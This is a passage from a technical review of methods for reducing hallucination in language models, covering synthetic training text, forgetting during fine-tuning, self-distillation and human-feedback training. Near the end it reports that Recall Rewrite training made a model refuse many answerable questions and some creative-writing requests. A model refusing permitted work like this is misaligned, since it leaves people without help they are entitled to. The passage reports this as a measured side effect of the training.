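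They multiplied the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, by 30 and mixed in much more ordinary pretraining text. To test this, they kept the training on the original pages at 5,000 steps and added equal amounts of pretraining text and Active Reading text from the rest of Wikipedia. As the original pages' share of the mixture fell from 80% to 2.5%, accuracy first dropped and then recovered, with no extra training on those pages.

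The errors along the way were typical hallucinations. When asked who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, a model from the middle of this range answered Geoffrey Hinton, who had won it in another year. The model had learned that Hinton was connected with the award but had confused the year.

Lin and colleagues attribute the recovery to the pretraining text and leave open why it helps. However, the amount of other Wikipedia text and the total length of training grew at the same time, so the experiment can't isolate the cause.

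The final model, WikiExpert-8B, started from Llama 3.1 8B. It was trained on a trillion tokens of Active Reading text from 6 million articles and a trillion tokens of pretraining text, each repeated four times, for 8 trillion tokens in total. The table compares its accuracy with that of larger models from 2024 on SimpleQA and two easier tests.

| Model | SimpleQA | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
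| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.3% | 64.3% | 29.0% |
| WikiExpert-8B | 23.5% | 68.5% | 31.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 9.1% | 71.9% | 33.2% |
| DeepSeek-V2 236B | 10.2% | 80.0% | 38.6% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 17.1% | 82.7% | 41.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 671B | 24.9% | 82.9% | 40.0% |

On SimpleQA, WikiExpert beat a model 50 times its size and nearly matched one 84 times its size. On the other two tests, which use less obscure facts, it improved only slightly and still scored below all the larger models. So synthetic text helped most with facts that rarely appear on the web.

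The large drop from 66% on the small collection to 23.5% is most likely due to interference between facts and the limited capacity of a small model. The training also gave each article far less synthetic text. The small collection received 4 billion words for a few thousand articles, or several hundred thousand words each, while WikiExpert's training data averages about 170,000 tokens per article. The SimpleQA questions that don't rely on Wikipedia are a minority, so they can't explain the drop.

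### What the text costs

*WRAP++* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which also starts from Wikipedia, puts the English edition at 8.4 billion tokens. By that count, WikiExpert's synthetic text is about 120 times as long as its source. WikiExpert was trained on 8 trillion tokens, more than half of the roughly 15 trillion that Meta used to pretrain Llama 3. The model also lost some of its other skills. Its score fell from 54.4% to 48.6% on school mathematics problems and from 48.0% to 39.4% on short programming tasks. On eight other tests, it lost at most about three points.

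WRAP++ makes synthetic questions from pairs of linked pages. It selects two pages if each links to the other, or if one links to the other and both link to a third. A model then writes questions that need facts from both pages, with answers that spell out the reasoning. For example, it pairs the pages on the film composers Hans Zimmer and Ludwig Göransson, who have both worked with the director Christopher Nolan. There are far more pairs than pages, so the method produced about 80 billion tokens. Questions from single pages yielded at most 5.4 billion, or 17.4 billion with more exhaustive prompts.

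Zhou and colleagues measured pass@128, the share of SimpleQA questions for which at least one of 128 sampled answers is right. This is much more lenient than accuracy. A model with a 1% chance of being right on each attempt would pass 72% of the time.

| Further training | Tokens | OLMo-3 7B | OLMo-3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 34.8% | 42.4% |
| Questions from single pages | 5.4 billion | 39.6% | 44.4% |
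| The same, with more exhaustive prompts | 17.4 billion | 43.7% | 47.9% |
| WRAP++ | about 80 billion | 49.1% | 54.0% |

With 8 billion tokens of WRAP++ text, the 7B model reached 45.1%, a gain of 10.4 points. The next 72 billion tokens added 4.0 points. At 8 billion tokens, WRAP++ was 2.5 points ahead of questions from single pages, so its text is somewhat better token for token, but much of its final lead comes from having more text to use.

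Training the 7B model on 8 billion tokens took 256 Nvidia H20 processors four and a half hours, or 1,152 processor-hours. WikiExpert is slightly larger and trained on a thousand times as many tokens, so it would have needed more than a million processor-hours on the same hardware. Generating the text also costs money. Tang and colleagues found that gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, cost about a fiftieth as much to use as GPT-4 Turbo, which generated EntiGraph's text.

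### More facts or fewer falsehoods

None of the published Active Reading results separates wrong answers from declined ones. On SimpleWikiQA, the share of questions not answered correctly was 84% after training on raw documents and 34% after Active Reading. If both models attempted every question, wrong answers fell by 50 percentage points. But if the first model declined 60% of the questions and the second declined none, wrong answers rose from 24% to 34%.

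Wrong answers probably fell, because both models started from a base model that had no training in declining to answer. For the facts in a small collection, Active Reading very likely reduces hallucination by replacing wrong guesses with right answers. There is no reason to expect it to reduce guessing on the remaining questions, because it doesn't train the model to recognise what it doesn't know. If WikiExpert guessed whenever it didn't know, 76.5% of its SimpleQA answers were wrong and its net score was −53, which is better than the original model's −85 but well below the zero that a model would score by always declining.

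Pass@128 gives even less information about hallucination, since a model passes even if 127 of its 128 answers are wrong. WRAP++'s results show that the model contains the facts, but not that it usually states them.

The most direct evidence on false statements comes from EntiGraph. Yang and colleagues prompted models to summarise the articles and books from memory, given only a title and author. GPT-4 split each summary into claims, checked them against the source, and counted the false ones and the important true ones. When asked for more detail, the model trained on raw text made many more false claims but added few that were true and important. The EntiGraph model added more important true claims, with only a small increase in false ones. In a smaller test with equal amounts of training text, it also made fewer false claims than a model trained on paraphrases. Synthetic text can therefore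 reduce falsehoods in long answers as well as short ones, at least about documents covered in the model's training.

### Errors from the generating model

In the lighthouse example, the association text calls Marta Quill an architect, but the document says only that she designed the lighthouse. She could have been an engineer. A generating model can add such details to millions of training texts without anyone noticing.

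The prompts in Active Reading do little to prevent this. Lin and colleagues included an instruction not to add material in their prompt for paraphrases, but not in their Active Reading prompts. *EVE* (2026), which uses Active Reading to build a model for Earth observation, has no such instruction in its generation prompt either. Some strategies even encourage additions. A model asked to associate an award winner with other people and events has to use its own memory, which the training is meant to correct. The high score on SimpleWikiQA suggests that the synthetic text usually gets the tested facts right, but the test doesn't measure false details around them. Lin and colleagues report no error rate for the trillion tokens.

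Yang and colleagues read a few of the books, compared part of their synthetic text with them and found no factual errors. They credit this to GPT-4 Turbo's ability and warn that harder material, such as a research paper, could cause more mistakes. Errors can also come from the choice of task. When Zhou and colleagues paired Wikipedia pages at random, the generator invented connections between unrelated subjects. Pass@128 fell only from 45.1% to 43.5%, so a recall test can largely miss invented material in the training data.

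The evidence is mixed on whether a stronger generator helps. Llama 3.1 8B learned more from its own text (66.3% on SimpleWikiQA) than from text written by the 70B model (62.3%). Lin and colleagues suggest that text close to a model's existing knowledge may be easier for it to learn. But replacing a 30B generator with a 235B one raised WRAP++'s pass@128 from 45.1% to 47.7%, and SPA also did better with a stronger generator.

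Errors in the source also pass into the synthetic text. The WRAP++ prompt forbids phrases such as "according to" and requires flat statements of fact, so that the model learns facts instead of references to a passage. As a result, a mistake on a Wikipedia page becomes a confident statement with no sign of its source.

### Facts outside the collection

Synthetic text can teach only what its source states or implies. It won't teach a model facts that are missing from Wikipedia or newer than the copy used for training, and confident study notes don't train the model to decline questions it can't answer. Training on one collection can also make the model worse at recalling what it learned earlier. Lin and colleagues needed a higher learning rate, which caused this problem until they added enough pretraining text.

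Looking facts up avoids some of these limits and works better when a question requires reasoning. On the full FinanceBench, the untrained 8B model with the right document in its prompt scored 44.4%, while the model trained with Active Reading scored 26.8%. The two approaches can also be combined. On QuALITY, the score was 56.2% with EntiGraph training alone, 60.4% with a search system alone, and 62.6% with both.

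## New facts that damage old ones, and the regularisation that prevents it

Fine-tuning a model on new facts can make it wrong about facts it used to get right. This happened with Active Reading when its training text grew to cover more of Wikipedia, but the cause is easier to find in smaller experiments. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) ran the first well-controlled one in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, varying how many of the training facts were new to the model.

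### Sorting facts by what the model already knows

The researchers used PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, and EntityQuestions, a set of short questions generated from the database Wikidata. They asked the base model each question ten times, with four different example questions in the prompt each time. Each time, they recorded its most likely answer and 16 answers sampled at random. They then sorted the questions into four categories.

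| Category | The model's answers | Example | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | The most likely answer is always right | Who founded Science of Mind? | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | The most likely answer is sometimes right | What is the capital of Toledo District? | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | Only sampled answers are ever right | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? | 17% |
| Unknown | No answer is ever right | Where is Benedict located? | 36% |

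They then built training sets of equal size with different shares of Unknown facts. The test questions covered other facts, so the model had to answer them from what it had learned in pretraining.

The model learned the Unknown facts much more slowly than the rest. After 5 to 10 epochs (passes through the data), when accuracy on a separate development set peaked, it had learned most of the known facts and few of the Unknown ones. Removing the Unknown facts from the training set made almost no difference at that point. After 50 epochs the model had learned everything, and the more Unknown facts the training set contained, the worse it did on the test. A simple formula fits the results well:

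test accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K and U are the numbers of known and Unknown facts the model has learned, each divided by the size of the training set. Learning Unknown facts equal to a tenth of the training set therefore lowers the score by about 0.8 points. The same pattern held for kinds of question that never appeared in training, but it was less than half as strong.

The damage to old knowledge is clearest when the model trains only on Unknown facts. After 50 epochs, it answered 55.8% of the HighlyKnown test questions correctly, against 98.4% after training on HighlyKnown facts. But training on MaybeKnown facts gave the highest accuracy over the whole test, 43.6%, compared with 40.5% for HighlyKnown facts, because it improved the model's recall of other half-known facts.

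Gekhman and colleagues suggest stopping training early or removing the Unknown facts. They also tried replacing the answers to Unknown facts with "I don't know", in a training set where half the facts were Unknown. With early stopping, accuracy on attempted questions rose from 43.0% to 61.8%, but the share of questions the model attempted fell to 58.7%. As a share of all questions, wrong answers fell from 57% to 22% and right answers from 43% to 36%.

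None of these remedies helps a developer who wants the model to learn the new facts.

### Self-distillation

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, treat the problem as forgetting. They count a wrong answer as a hallucination only if the model answered the question correctly before fine-tuning, which excludes errors about things it never learned.

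Their main experiments used Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a small open-weight model, and four kinds of fact, such as which country a place is in. The training set contained 8,000 HighlyKnown facts and 8,000 Unknown facts, and the researchers held back other HighlyKnown facts for testing. Accuracy on these held-out facts rose to 93% while the model was learning the question format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the Unknown facts. When the researchers left the Unknown facts out, accuracy didn't fall.

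Self-distillation adds a penalty to the loss for moving away from a frozen earlier copy of the model. The frozen copy is called the teacher, and the model in training is the student:

loss = prediction loss + λ × distillation loss

distillation loss = τ² × average of KL( teacher ‖ student ) over the tokens in the batch

The prediction loss is the usual next-token loss. The distillation loss compares the probabilities that the two copies assign to each next token in the same training example. The temperature τ divides the models' raw scores before they are converted to probabilities. Values below 1 increase the differences between scores, so the penalty concentrates on the most likely tokens. The factor τ² offsets the temperature's effect on the size of the training steps, and λ sets the weight of the penalty.

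The recipe has three steps:

1. Train for one epoch on known facts only, so that the model learns the question format.
2. Freeze a copy of the model as the teacher.
3. Continue training on known and new facts together, with λ = 1 and τ = 0.5.

When the researchers skipped the first step and used the original base model as the teacher, the student learned new facts more slowly and did worse on the held-out ones, perhaps because the penalty also slowed its learning of the question format.

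The student can learn new facts even though the teacher gets them wrong. Suppose the training data places an invented city, Bergadena, in Greece, and the teacher gives Turkey a probability of 40%, Italy 30%, Spain 20% and Greece 10%. With λ and τ both set to 1, the loss on that token is lowest when the student's probabilities are halfway between the teacher's and the training answer. Greece then gets 55%, Turkey 20%, Italy 15% and Spain 10%. The new answer becomes the most likely one, while the others keep their relative order. Ordinary fine-tuning would keep pushing Greece towards 100%. At τ = 0.5 the figures differ, but the new answer still gets more than half the probability.

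This kind of regularisation uses no information about what is true. Self-distillation takes the earlier model as its reference, so it protects the model's existing errors along with its correct answers. The learning rule in Wu and colleagues' proof relied instead on a collection of candidate fact sets.

### Penalties on outputs and penalties on weights

With self-distillation, accuracy on held-out facts fell by only about 2 points from its peak, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts. Kaplan and colleagues compared this with methods that restrict the model's weights (its parameters). One penalises the squared distance between the model's weights and those of an earlier copy. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) does the same but penalises changes more heavily in weights that seem important for earlier tasks. LoRA trains a small set of added weights, and weight decay continually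 shrinks all the weights towards zero. The table shows the best setting of each method.

| Training | Held-out facts | New facts learned |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.780 | 0.946 |
| Weight decay | 0.804 | 0.909 |
| Distance from earlier weights | 0.809 | 0.949 |
| EWC | 0.826 | 0.948 |
| LoRA | 0.834 | 0.948 |
| Self-distillation | 0.908 | 0.934 |
| Attention layers only | 0.931 | 0.010 |
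| Known facts only | 0.958 | – |

Stronger weight penalties didn't close the gap. A stronger EWC penalty raised held-out accuracy to 0.869, but the model learned only 44% of the new facts. The comparison is slightly unfair to EWC, which needs data from the earlier task to identify the weights that matter. Only the developer has Qwen's pretraining data, so the researchers estimated the importance of each weight from a sample of the known facts.

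Training only the attention layers protected old facts by preventing the model from learning new ones. Language models alternate between attention layers, which move information from one token to another, and feed-forward layers, which process each token separately and seem to store many of the facts. With the feed-forward layers frozen, the model still learned the question format and answered 95% of the known training questions correctly, but it learned only 1% of the new facts. Freezing these layers is useful when developers want to teach a style or format and don't need the model to learn the facts in the examples. An appendix to the paper states that training the whole attention block doesn't prevent forgetting, but the paper's tables show that it does, at least on the 1.5B model.

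Two larger models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, gave similar results. Their accuracy on held-out facts was 85–86% after ordinary fine-tuning, about 95% after self-distillation, and 95–97% after training without new facts. Accuracy on MaybeKnown facts fell further, by 18 or 19 points under ordinary fine-tuning, and self-distillation prevented about 90% of that loss. Kaplan and colleagues didn't test reasoning models or any model above 8 billion parameters, so the size of the effect in today's leading models is unknown.

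Leaving out new facts can also do some harm. On the 1.5B model, training only on HighlyKnown facts reduced accuracy on WeaklyKnown ones from around 16% to 4 or 5%, while ordinary fine-tuning left it at about 14%. This fits Gekhman and colleagues' finding that the best-known facts aren't the best training data.

### A test on ordinary instructions

Real fine-tuning data rarely consists of isolated facts. Kaplan and colleagues therefore trained the 1.5B model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a collection of instructions and responses in which facts appear only incidentally. A larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, picked out the facts in the data and wrote questions about them. The researchers tested the 1.5B model on 229 held-out questions that it had reliably answered before this training, and measured how often Llama preferred the smaller model's responses to reference answers on 200 instructions.

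| Training | Responses preferred | Held-out facts at the end |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.8% | 0.820 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 50.5% | 0.795 |
| Self-distillation | 52.3% | 0.852 |
| Attention layers only | 47.2% | 0.860 |

Self-distillation preserved more facts without making the responses worse, but the evidence is weaker than in the main experiment. The difference between 0.795 and 0.852 is 13 questions, and the untrained model's preference score varied by two points between runs.

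Ordinary fine-tuning also reached 0.869 after three epochs, higher than either remedy at any point, before dropping to 0.803 in the fourth. A developer who monitored factual accuracy could have stopped after the third epoch. On this dataset, therefore, self-distillation mainly protected against training too long.

### Invented cities and random identifiers

Kaplan and colleagues considered three explanations for the forgetting. Fine-tuning might teach a model to produce an answer whether or not it has learned one. New facts might take up the model's limited storage space. Or learning a new fact might disturb existing facts that the model represents in a similar way, which the researchers call interference.

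To separate these, they taught the 1.5B model invented places, each paired with a real country. In one condition, the places had names built from pieces of real ones, such as Bergadena, from Bergamo and Pasadena. In the other, they had random identifiers such as Loc_fcfb46ee. The questions, countries and number of facts were the same in both conditions, and the model learned all the new facts each time.

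Accuracy on real places fell by 39 points after training on a million new facts whose invented names resembled real ones. When random identifiers replaced those names, it fell by 0 to 4 points at every scale from a thousand to a million facts. If the model had run out of storage space, the damage should have been similar in both cases.

The damage also increased gradually with the names' similarity to real cities. The researchers made intermediate names by replacing one or two pieces of each invented name with pieces of random identifiers. They then measured the cosine similarity between the base model's internal representations of each kind of name and its representations of real cities. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way.

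| Type of name | Similarity to real cities | Fall in accuracy after 10,000 new facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| One piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

The experiment is weaker evidence against the first explanation. A model could learn to guess only when it sees a random identifier, which would also leave its accuracy on real places intact. Both processes may contribute.

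### Bergadena and Milan

Kaplan and colleagues explain interference with a simple model of memory. Each subject has a vector called its key, and each answer has a vector of its own. The memory is a matrix W that links the two, and the score of an answer y for a subject x is

score = u_y · W k_x

where k_x is the subject's key and u_y is the answer's vector. The model gives the answer with the highest score. Milan is stored correctly as long as Italy scores higher for it than any other country.

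A training step on "Bergadena is in Greece" changes W. The resulting change in any country's score for Milan is

change = η × [ u_y · (u_Greece − ū) ] × [ k_Bergadena · k_Milan ]

Here η is the learning rate and ū is the average of the answer vectors, weighted by the probabilities the model currently gives them. The first bracket is large for Greece and is the same for every old fact. The second bracket is the overlap between the two keys, which determines how much of the change reaches Milan.

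Suppose training raises Greece's score for Bergadena by 4, and Italy leads Greece by 2 for Milan. If the overlap is 0.71, the average for name-like inventions, Greece's score for Milan rises by about 2.8 and the model now places Milan in Greece. If the new place is a random identifier with an overlap of 0.45, Greece gains 1.8 and Italy stays ahead. (This ignores the smaller change in Italy's own score.)

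When a model learns many facts, their effects on Milan partly cancel, because different facts favour different countries. The typical disturbance then grows with

η × √( M × average squared overlap / d )

where M is the number of new facts and d is the length of the vectors. A hundred times as many facts make it ten times as large. The chance of forgetting a fact depends on how this disturbance compares with the lead of the right answer, which may be why half-known facts suffer most.

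The formula predicts which facts are more at risk, but not how many the model will forget. The derivation assumes, among other things, that every new fact has a different answer, but in the experiments, countries repeat as answers. The paper also calls the overlap of random identifiers negligible, which is hard to reconcile with a measured similarity of 0.45.

The same account may also explain why penalties on weights work badly. Storing Bergadena and Loc_fcfb46ee can require equally large changes to W, although only Bergadena risks interfering with Milan. A penalty on the size of the change restrains both equally, so if it is strong enough to protect Milan, it also prevents the model from learning harmless facts. The KL penalty acts instead on the probabilities of the answers, which are what interference damages. It is computed only on the training examples, so it doesn't measure changes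 to Milan directly. Kaplan and colleagues argue that it still protects Milan because the model represents Milan and Bergadena similarly, so limiting unnecessary changes for one limits them for the other.

Two further experiments support this. In the first, the researchers applied the penalty only to the 76 tokens to which the teacher gave the highest probabilities at each position, about 0.05% of the vocabulary. This worked as well as the full penalty, with a fall of about 3 points on held-out facts. In the second, they applied it to 76 random tokens, and the fall was about 10 points, the same as with ordinary fine-tuning.

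In the other, they tracked how far training moved the internal representations of real places, measured as one minus the cosine similarity. Learning the question format moved them by about 5%. Ordinary fine-tuning on name-like places increased this to 11%, while either self-distillation or training on random identifiers kept it near 5%.

### Facts that are hidden but not erased

A model may still store a fact that it no longer gives as an answer. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, trained a small model on biographies of two groups of invented people, A and B, whose hometowns, employers and other details were drawn from different sets. They then fine-tuned the model on new people whose details came from B's set. Recall of facts about group A collapsed almost at once, partly recovered although the model never saw those people again, and then slowly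 declined.

The researchers trace the collapse to a change that affects all old facts together. At the start of fine-tuning, every new answer comes from B's set, so training pushes all the model's representations in a direction that favours those answers. The facts about group A remain distinct from one another, but answers from B's set now outscore the correct ones. Later the model has to tell the new people apart, which the shared shift makes harder, so training partly reverses the shift and the old facts reappear. The slow decline at the end is lasting and comes from changes to individual facts.

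In OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained open model, recall of the old facts collapsed and recovered in the same way when the new facts were about invented people with randomly assigned details. It didn't recover when the new facts were about real products and their manufacturers. The researchers suggest that the kind of product helps predict the kind of manufacturer, so the shared push stays useful. Removing a single direction from each weight update still restored most of the old facts, but also reduced recall of the new ones.

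*Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) finds a similar gap after fine-tuning on medical questions. In multiple-choice tests, the models could still recognise correct answers that they failed to produce on their own. A form of self-distillation that applies the penalty to unlabelled, non-medical text recovered part of the lost recall in all three models tested.

A hidden fact and an erased one both lead to a wrong answer for the user, but developers may be able to restore a hidden fact without teaching it again. Some facts were probably erased in Kaplan and colleagues' runs. The representations of real places moved relative to one another as well as together, and Palit and colleagues associate relative movement with lasting loss.

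The two accounts also disagree about how much the choice of new answers matters. Palit and colleagues say old facts collapse only when the new answers come from a limited part of the vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues found that the type of answer hardly mattered. With a million name-like places, accuracy fell by 38 to 41 points whether they paired the places with real countries, invented ones or random labels.

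### Similar wording and weaker attention

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, found that how new facts are distributed matters more than their overall share. They taught a model four kinds of fact about invented people: birth year, death year, degree subject and university. When all the training facts of one kind were new, accuracy on known facts of that kind fell by more than half. When the training set kept some known facts of that kind, accuracy fell slowly at first, and sharply only when new facts dominated.

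The researchers link the damage to attention. As the model learned new facts, it gave less weight to the person's name in the question and more to the surrounding words. Penalising changes to the output of the attention layers reduced the damage. So did a simpler method called KnownPatch, which saves some known facts for the end of training. When known facts made up the last 20% of the data, accuracy came close to that of a model trained only on known facts. Mixing the same facts in at random worked less well. The main experiments used a 1.5B model, but the researchers repeated the most important ones on models of up to 32B.

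This emphasis on attention conflicts with some evidence. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) reports that attention patterns stay fairly stable during fine-tuning and that most changes occur in the feed-forward layers. Kaplan and colleagues' freezing experiment supports this, since training only the feed-forward layers caused as much forgetting as training the whole model. The reduced attention to names could result from changes elsewhere in the model, although the success of the attention penalty suggests that it plays some part in the forgetting.

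Dang and colleagues also tested what makes the damage spread from one task to another. They rewrote reasoning tasks so that the wording and the meaning varied separately. When the wording stayed similar, accuracy fell by 18.8 points if the meaning was the same and 16.6 if it was different. When the wording changed, accuracy fell by 6.7 and 5.9 points respectively. In Kaplan and colleagues' study, Bergadena resembles Bergamo only in its spelling, although they describe their name-like places as semantically similar to real ones. Both sets of results are consistent with damage spreading more through shared wording than through shared meaning.

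### Mixing the model's own words into the data

Training on a model's own outputs generally causes less forgetting than training on text from elsewhere, according to the review of earlier work in *InstructReplay* (2026). *MIXSD* (2026) uses this to teach new facts without a separate penalty. The base model writes the training answers, predicting each token twice, once with the new fact in its prompt and once without. A random draw determines which prediction supplies the token. The model then trains on the finished text with the ordinary loss.

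The mixing rate is the share of tokens that come from the prediction without the fact. A higher rate keeps the text closer to what the model would normally write, but can replace the new fact with a wrong guess. At a rate of 0.7, recall of the new facts fell to between 71% and 85%, depending on the model.

The table shows results for a rate of 0.5 on a small set of invented facts. The average covers five tests: three in mathematics, one in programming, and MMLU, a set of exam questions on many subjects.

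| Model | Training | New facts recalled | Average of five tests | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | None | 0% | 56.5% | 58.5% |
| | Ordinary fine-tuning | 99% | 14.3% | 34.8% |
| | MixSD | 97% | 40.3% | 34.7% |
| Qwen3 4B | None | 0% | 82.6% | 77.6% |
| | Ordinary fine-tuning | 100% | 43.2% | 68.1% |
| | MixSD | 89% | 77.5% | 59.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | None | 0% | 72.2% | 73.1% |
| | Ordinary fine-tuning | 100% | 46.1% | 67.4% |
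| | MixSD | 97% | 72.4% | 71.5% |

MixSD preserved mathematical ability very well. MMLU is the closest of the five to a test of stored facts, and there MixSD beat ordinary fine-tuning only on the 8B model and did clearly worse on the 4B model. So the method is a good way to prevent general damage, but the evidence that it protects old facts is weak. The paper compares it with another form of self-distillation, in which the student trains on its own answers, but not with Kaplan and colleagues' version.

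Two of its other findings support the interference account. Across about 40 saved versions of each model, the loss of ability correlated with the direction of the change in the weights (0.56 to 0.82) but hardly at all with its size. The invented facts also turned up in answers to unrelated questions. After ordinary fine-tuning on a larger set of these facts, about half of the 1.7B model's wrong answers on MMLU contained invented names from the training data, compared with at most 3.4% after training with MixSD.

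### Training only on what the model already knows

Developers often fine-tune a model to teach it how to respond, and any new facts in the examples are incidental. In that case, they can remove those facts from the training answers. Gekhman and colleagues did this with short questions, where each example contains one fact. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to long answers, which may mix known and unknown facts.

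Their main method, Recall Rewrite, works as follows:

1. A larger model splits each training answer into separate claims and picks out those that require knowledge.
2. It writes five questions about each of these claims, and the base model answers each question twice.
3. The claim counts as known if at least two of the questions receive an answer that supports it and no more than two receive one that contradicts it.
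4. The larger model rewrites the training answer without the unknown claims, or replaces it with a refusal if too little is left.

The researchers applied this method to 3,467 examples from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers, with Qwen3 4B as the base model. The method removed 20.6% of the claims that required knowledge and turned 302 answers into refusals.

They compared it with three other methods. FLAME replaces the training answers with ones written by the base model itself. Evidence Rewrite does the same, but first checks the claims against Wikipedia and removes unsupported ones. UNIT-cut keeps the original answers but removes claims the base model gives a low probability.

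The test prompts asked for biographies of 500 people, or for descriptions of 500 varied subjects from a set called WildHalu. An automatic checker compared each claim with Wikipedia or Google results. The counts of false claims below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Training answers | Biographies: true claims | False claims | Refusals | WildHalu: true claims | False claims | Refusals |
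|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5,061 | 9,000 | 4 | 8,059 | 2,460 | 2 |
| FLAME | 5,066 | 9,830 | 6 | 7,882 | 2,920 | 6 |
| UNIT-cut | 5,043 | 6,140 | 3 | 8,111 | 1,880 | 0 |
| Evidence Rewrite | 3,663 | 5,000 | 6 | 7,842 | 1,950 | 1 |
| Recall Rewrite | 2,561 | 2,000 | 252 | 6,157 | 1,160 | 55 |

Recall Rewrite removed more than three-quarters of the false claims from the biographies, but also half of the true ones. UNIT-cut removed about a third of the false claims and almost none of the true ones. Which is better depends on how much harm a false claim does compared with a missing true one. FLAME made matters slightly worse, so a model's own answers don't reliably show what it knows.

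Becker and colleagues also report that Recall Rewrite raises FActScore on the biographies from 34.1% to 76.4%. Their version of the score counts every refusal as a perfect answer, and the model refused half of the prompts. The biographies it did write averaged about 52%.

The most direct evidence that unknown facts cause the problem comes from an experiment that varied only the share of known claims in the training answers. When all the training claims were known, 51.8% of the claims in the model's biographies were true, compared with 39.5% when half were known and 39.1% when none were. Removing only some of the unknown claims may achieve very little. The training data contained the same number of refusals each time, but the model refused to write 214 biographies when all the claims were known, 13 when half were and 4 when none were. Unknown facts in the training answers seem to make a model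 less likely to refuse, which supports the idea that fine-tuning can teach it to guess. *Don't Make It Up* also finds that fine-tuning on new facts makes a model less likely to say it doesn't know, and proposes a method that limits changes to the model's internal activity.

Some of the extra refusals were inappropriate. In a test that mixed answerable questions with questions about things that don't exist, Recall Rewrite raised the model's refusal rate from 51% to 79% on the unanswerable questions, but also from 24% to 47% on the answerable ones. On an instruction-following test, the model refused 30 of 541 prompts, mostly requests for creative writing. Its average score on four general tests fell by only 0.9 points.

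Results on a second model, OLMo 3 7B, were similar but smaller. The share of true claims in its biographies rose from 37.3% to 47.3%, while their number fell from 5,347 to 3,730. Both tests involve describing one named subject, so they don't measure how the method affects other long answers, such as explanations or advice.

Recall Rewrite also takes a lot of computation for the size of its dataset. The base model had to generate some 400,000 answers, ten for each of about 40,000 claims, to produce fewer than 3,500 examples. The dataset is also specific to that base model, because another model would have learned different facts and would need its own rewritten data. When developers use self-distillation on ordinary instructions, they don't need to sort claims this way, but they do have to run the teacher alongside the student throughout training.

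## Human preferences and human corrections: from InstructGPT to RLHF-V

Human raters can also bring facts into training, but their most common kind of judgment, choosing the better of two answers, contains little information about facts. Suppose a prompt asks who designed the fictional Orrin lighthouse and when it opened. One answer is well written and correctly names Marta Quill, but gives the date as 1847 instead of 1874. The other is clumsy but has both facts right. If the rater prefers the first answer, preference tuning makes all of it more likely, including the wrong date. If both answers have the wrong date, the rater's choice can't supply the right one. The rater may also not have checked either date.

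### InstructGPT

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors supplied the judgments. The training had three stages:

1. Contractors wrote target answers, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts.
2. Contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, for about 33,000 prompts. OpenAI trained a reward model to predict these rankings.
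3. OpenAI used the reward model's scores for reinforcement learning, with a KL penalty for moving away from the model produced by the first stage.

A ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairs. For each pair, the reward model's loss is

loss = − log σ( r(better) − r(worse) )

where r is the score it gives an answer. A difference of 1 between two scores corresponds to a predicted 73% chance that a rater prefers the higher-scoring answer. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and to save money, OpenAI usually had only one of them label each comparison.

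To measure hallucination, contractors checked answers to tasks such as summarising, which should use only information from the user's text, and marked those that added anything else. This is stricter than counting falsehoods, since an added detail may be true. On these tasks, GPT-3 added information in 41% of its answers and InstructGPT in 21%.

That comparison combines the effects of the target answers and the rankings. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, the post that announced the models, also gives results for the version trained only on target answers. The post's figures combine several model sizes, and the hallucination rate it reports for InstructGPT is a little lower than the paper's.

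| Model | Answers with invented content | TruthfulQA score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 41.4% | 0.224 |
| Target answers only | 7.8% | 0.206 |
| InstructGPT (target answers and rankings) | 17.2% | 0.413 |

Invented content was more than twice as common after training on the rankings as before it. One likely reason is that the contractors were told to put helpfulness first when they labelled training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluation. The earlier model may also have invented less because it wrote less. The figures don't measure coverage, so they can't rule this out.

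On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, training on the rankings nearly doubled the score, while training on the target answers alone didn't help. So preferences can make a model more truthful on some tasks and less faithful to its input on others.

### Correcting only what is false

In *RLHF-V* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2023), annotators correct an answer instead of ranking it. The method is designed for models that take an image as well as text. When such a model describes an object that isn't in the picture, the error is an intrinsic hallucination because it contradicts the input.

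Annotators often disagree about which of two long descriptions is better, because each has its own mistakes. Even a clear preference doesn't show what the correct description would be. Two descriptions also differ in style and wording, and a model may learn those differences instead of the factual ones. RLHF-V avoids this by having the annotator rewrite only the false segments. The following example is invented, with the changed segments in bold.

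| Version | Description |
|---|---|
| Model's description | The clock on the kitchen wall shows **ten past nine**. **Two women are** standing beside the stove, and there is a bowl of **oranges** on the table. |
| Annotator's correction | The clock on the kitchen wall shows **twenty past eleven**. **A woman is** standing beside the stove, and there is a bowl of **lemons** on the table. |

The original and corrected versions form a preference pair, with the corrected version as the better answer. Each correction marks a particular statement as false and replaces it with a true one. Kalavasis and colleagues' proof gives a theoretical reason to include such false examples in training.

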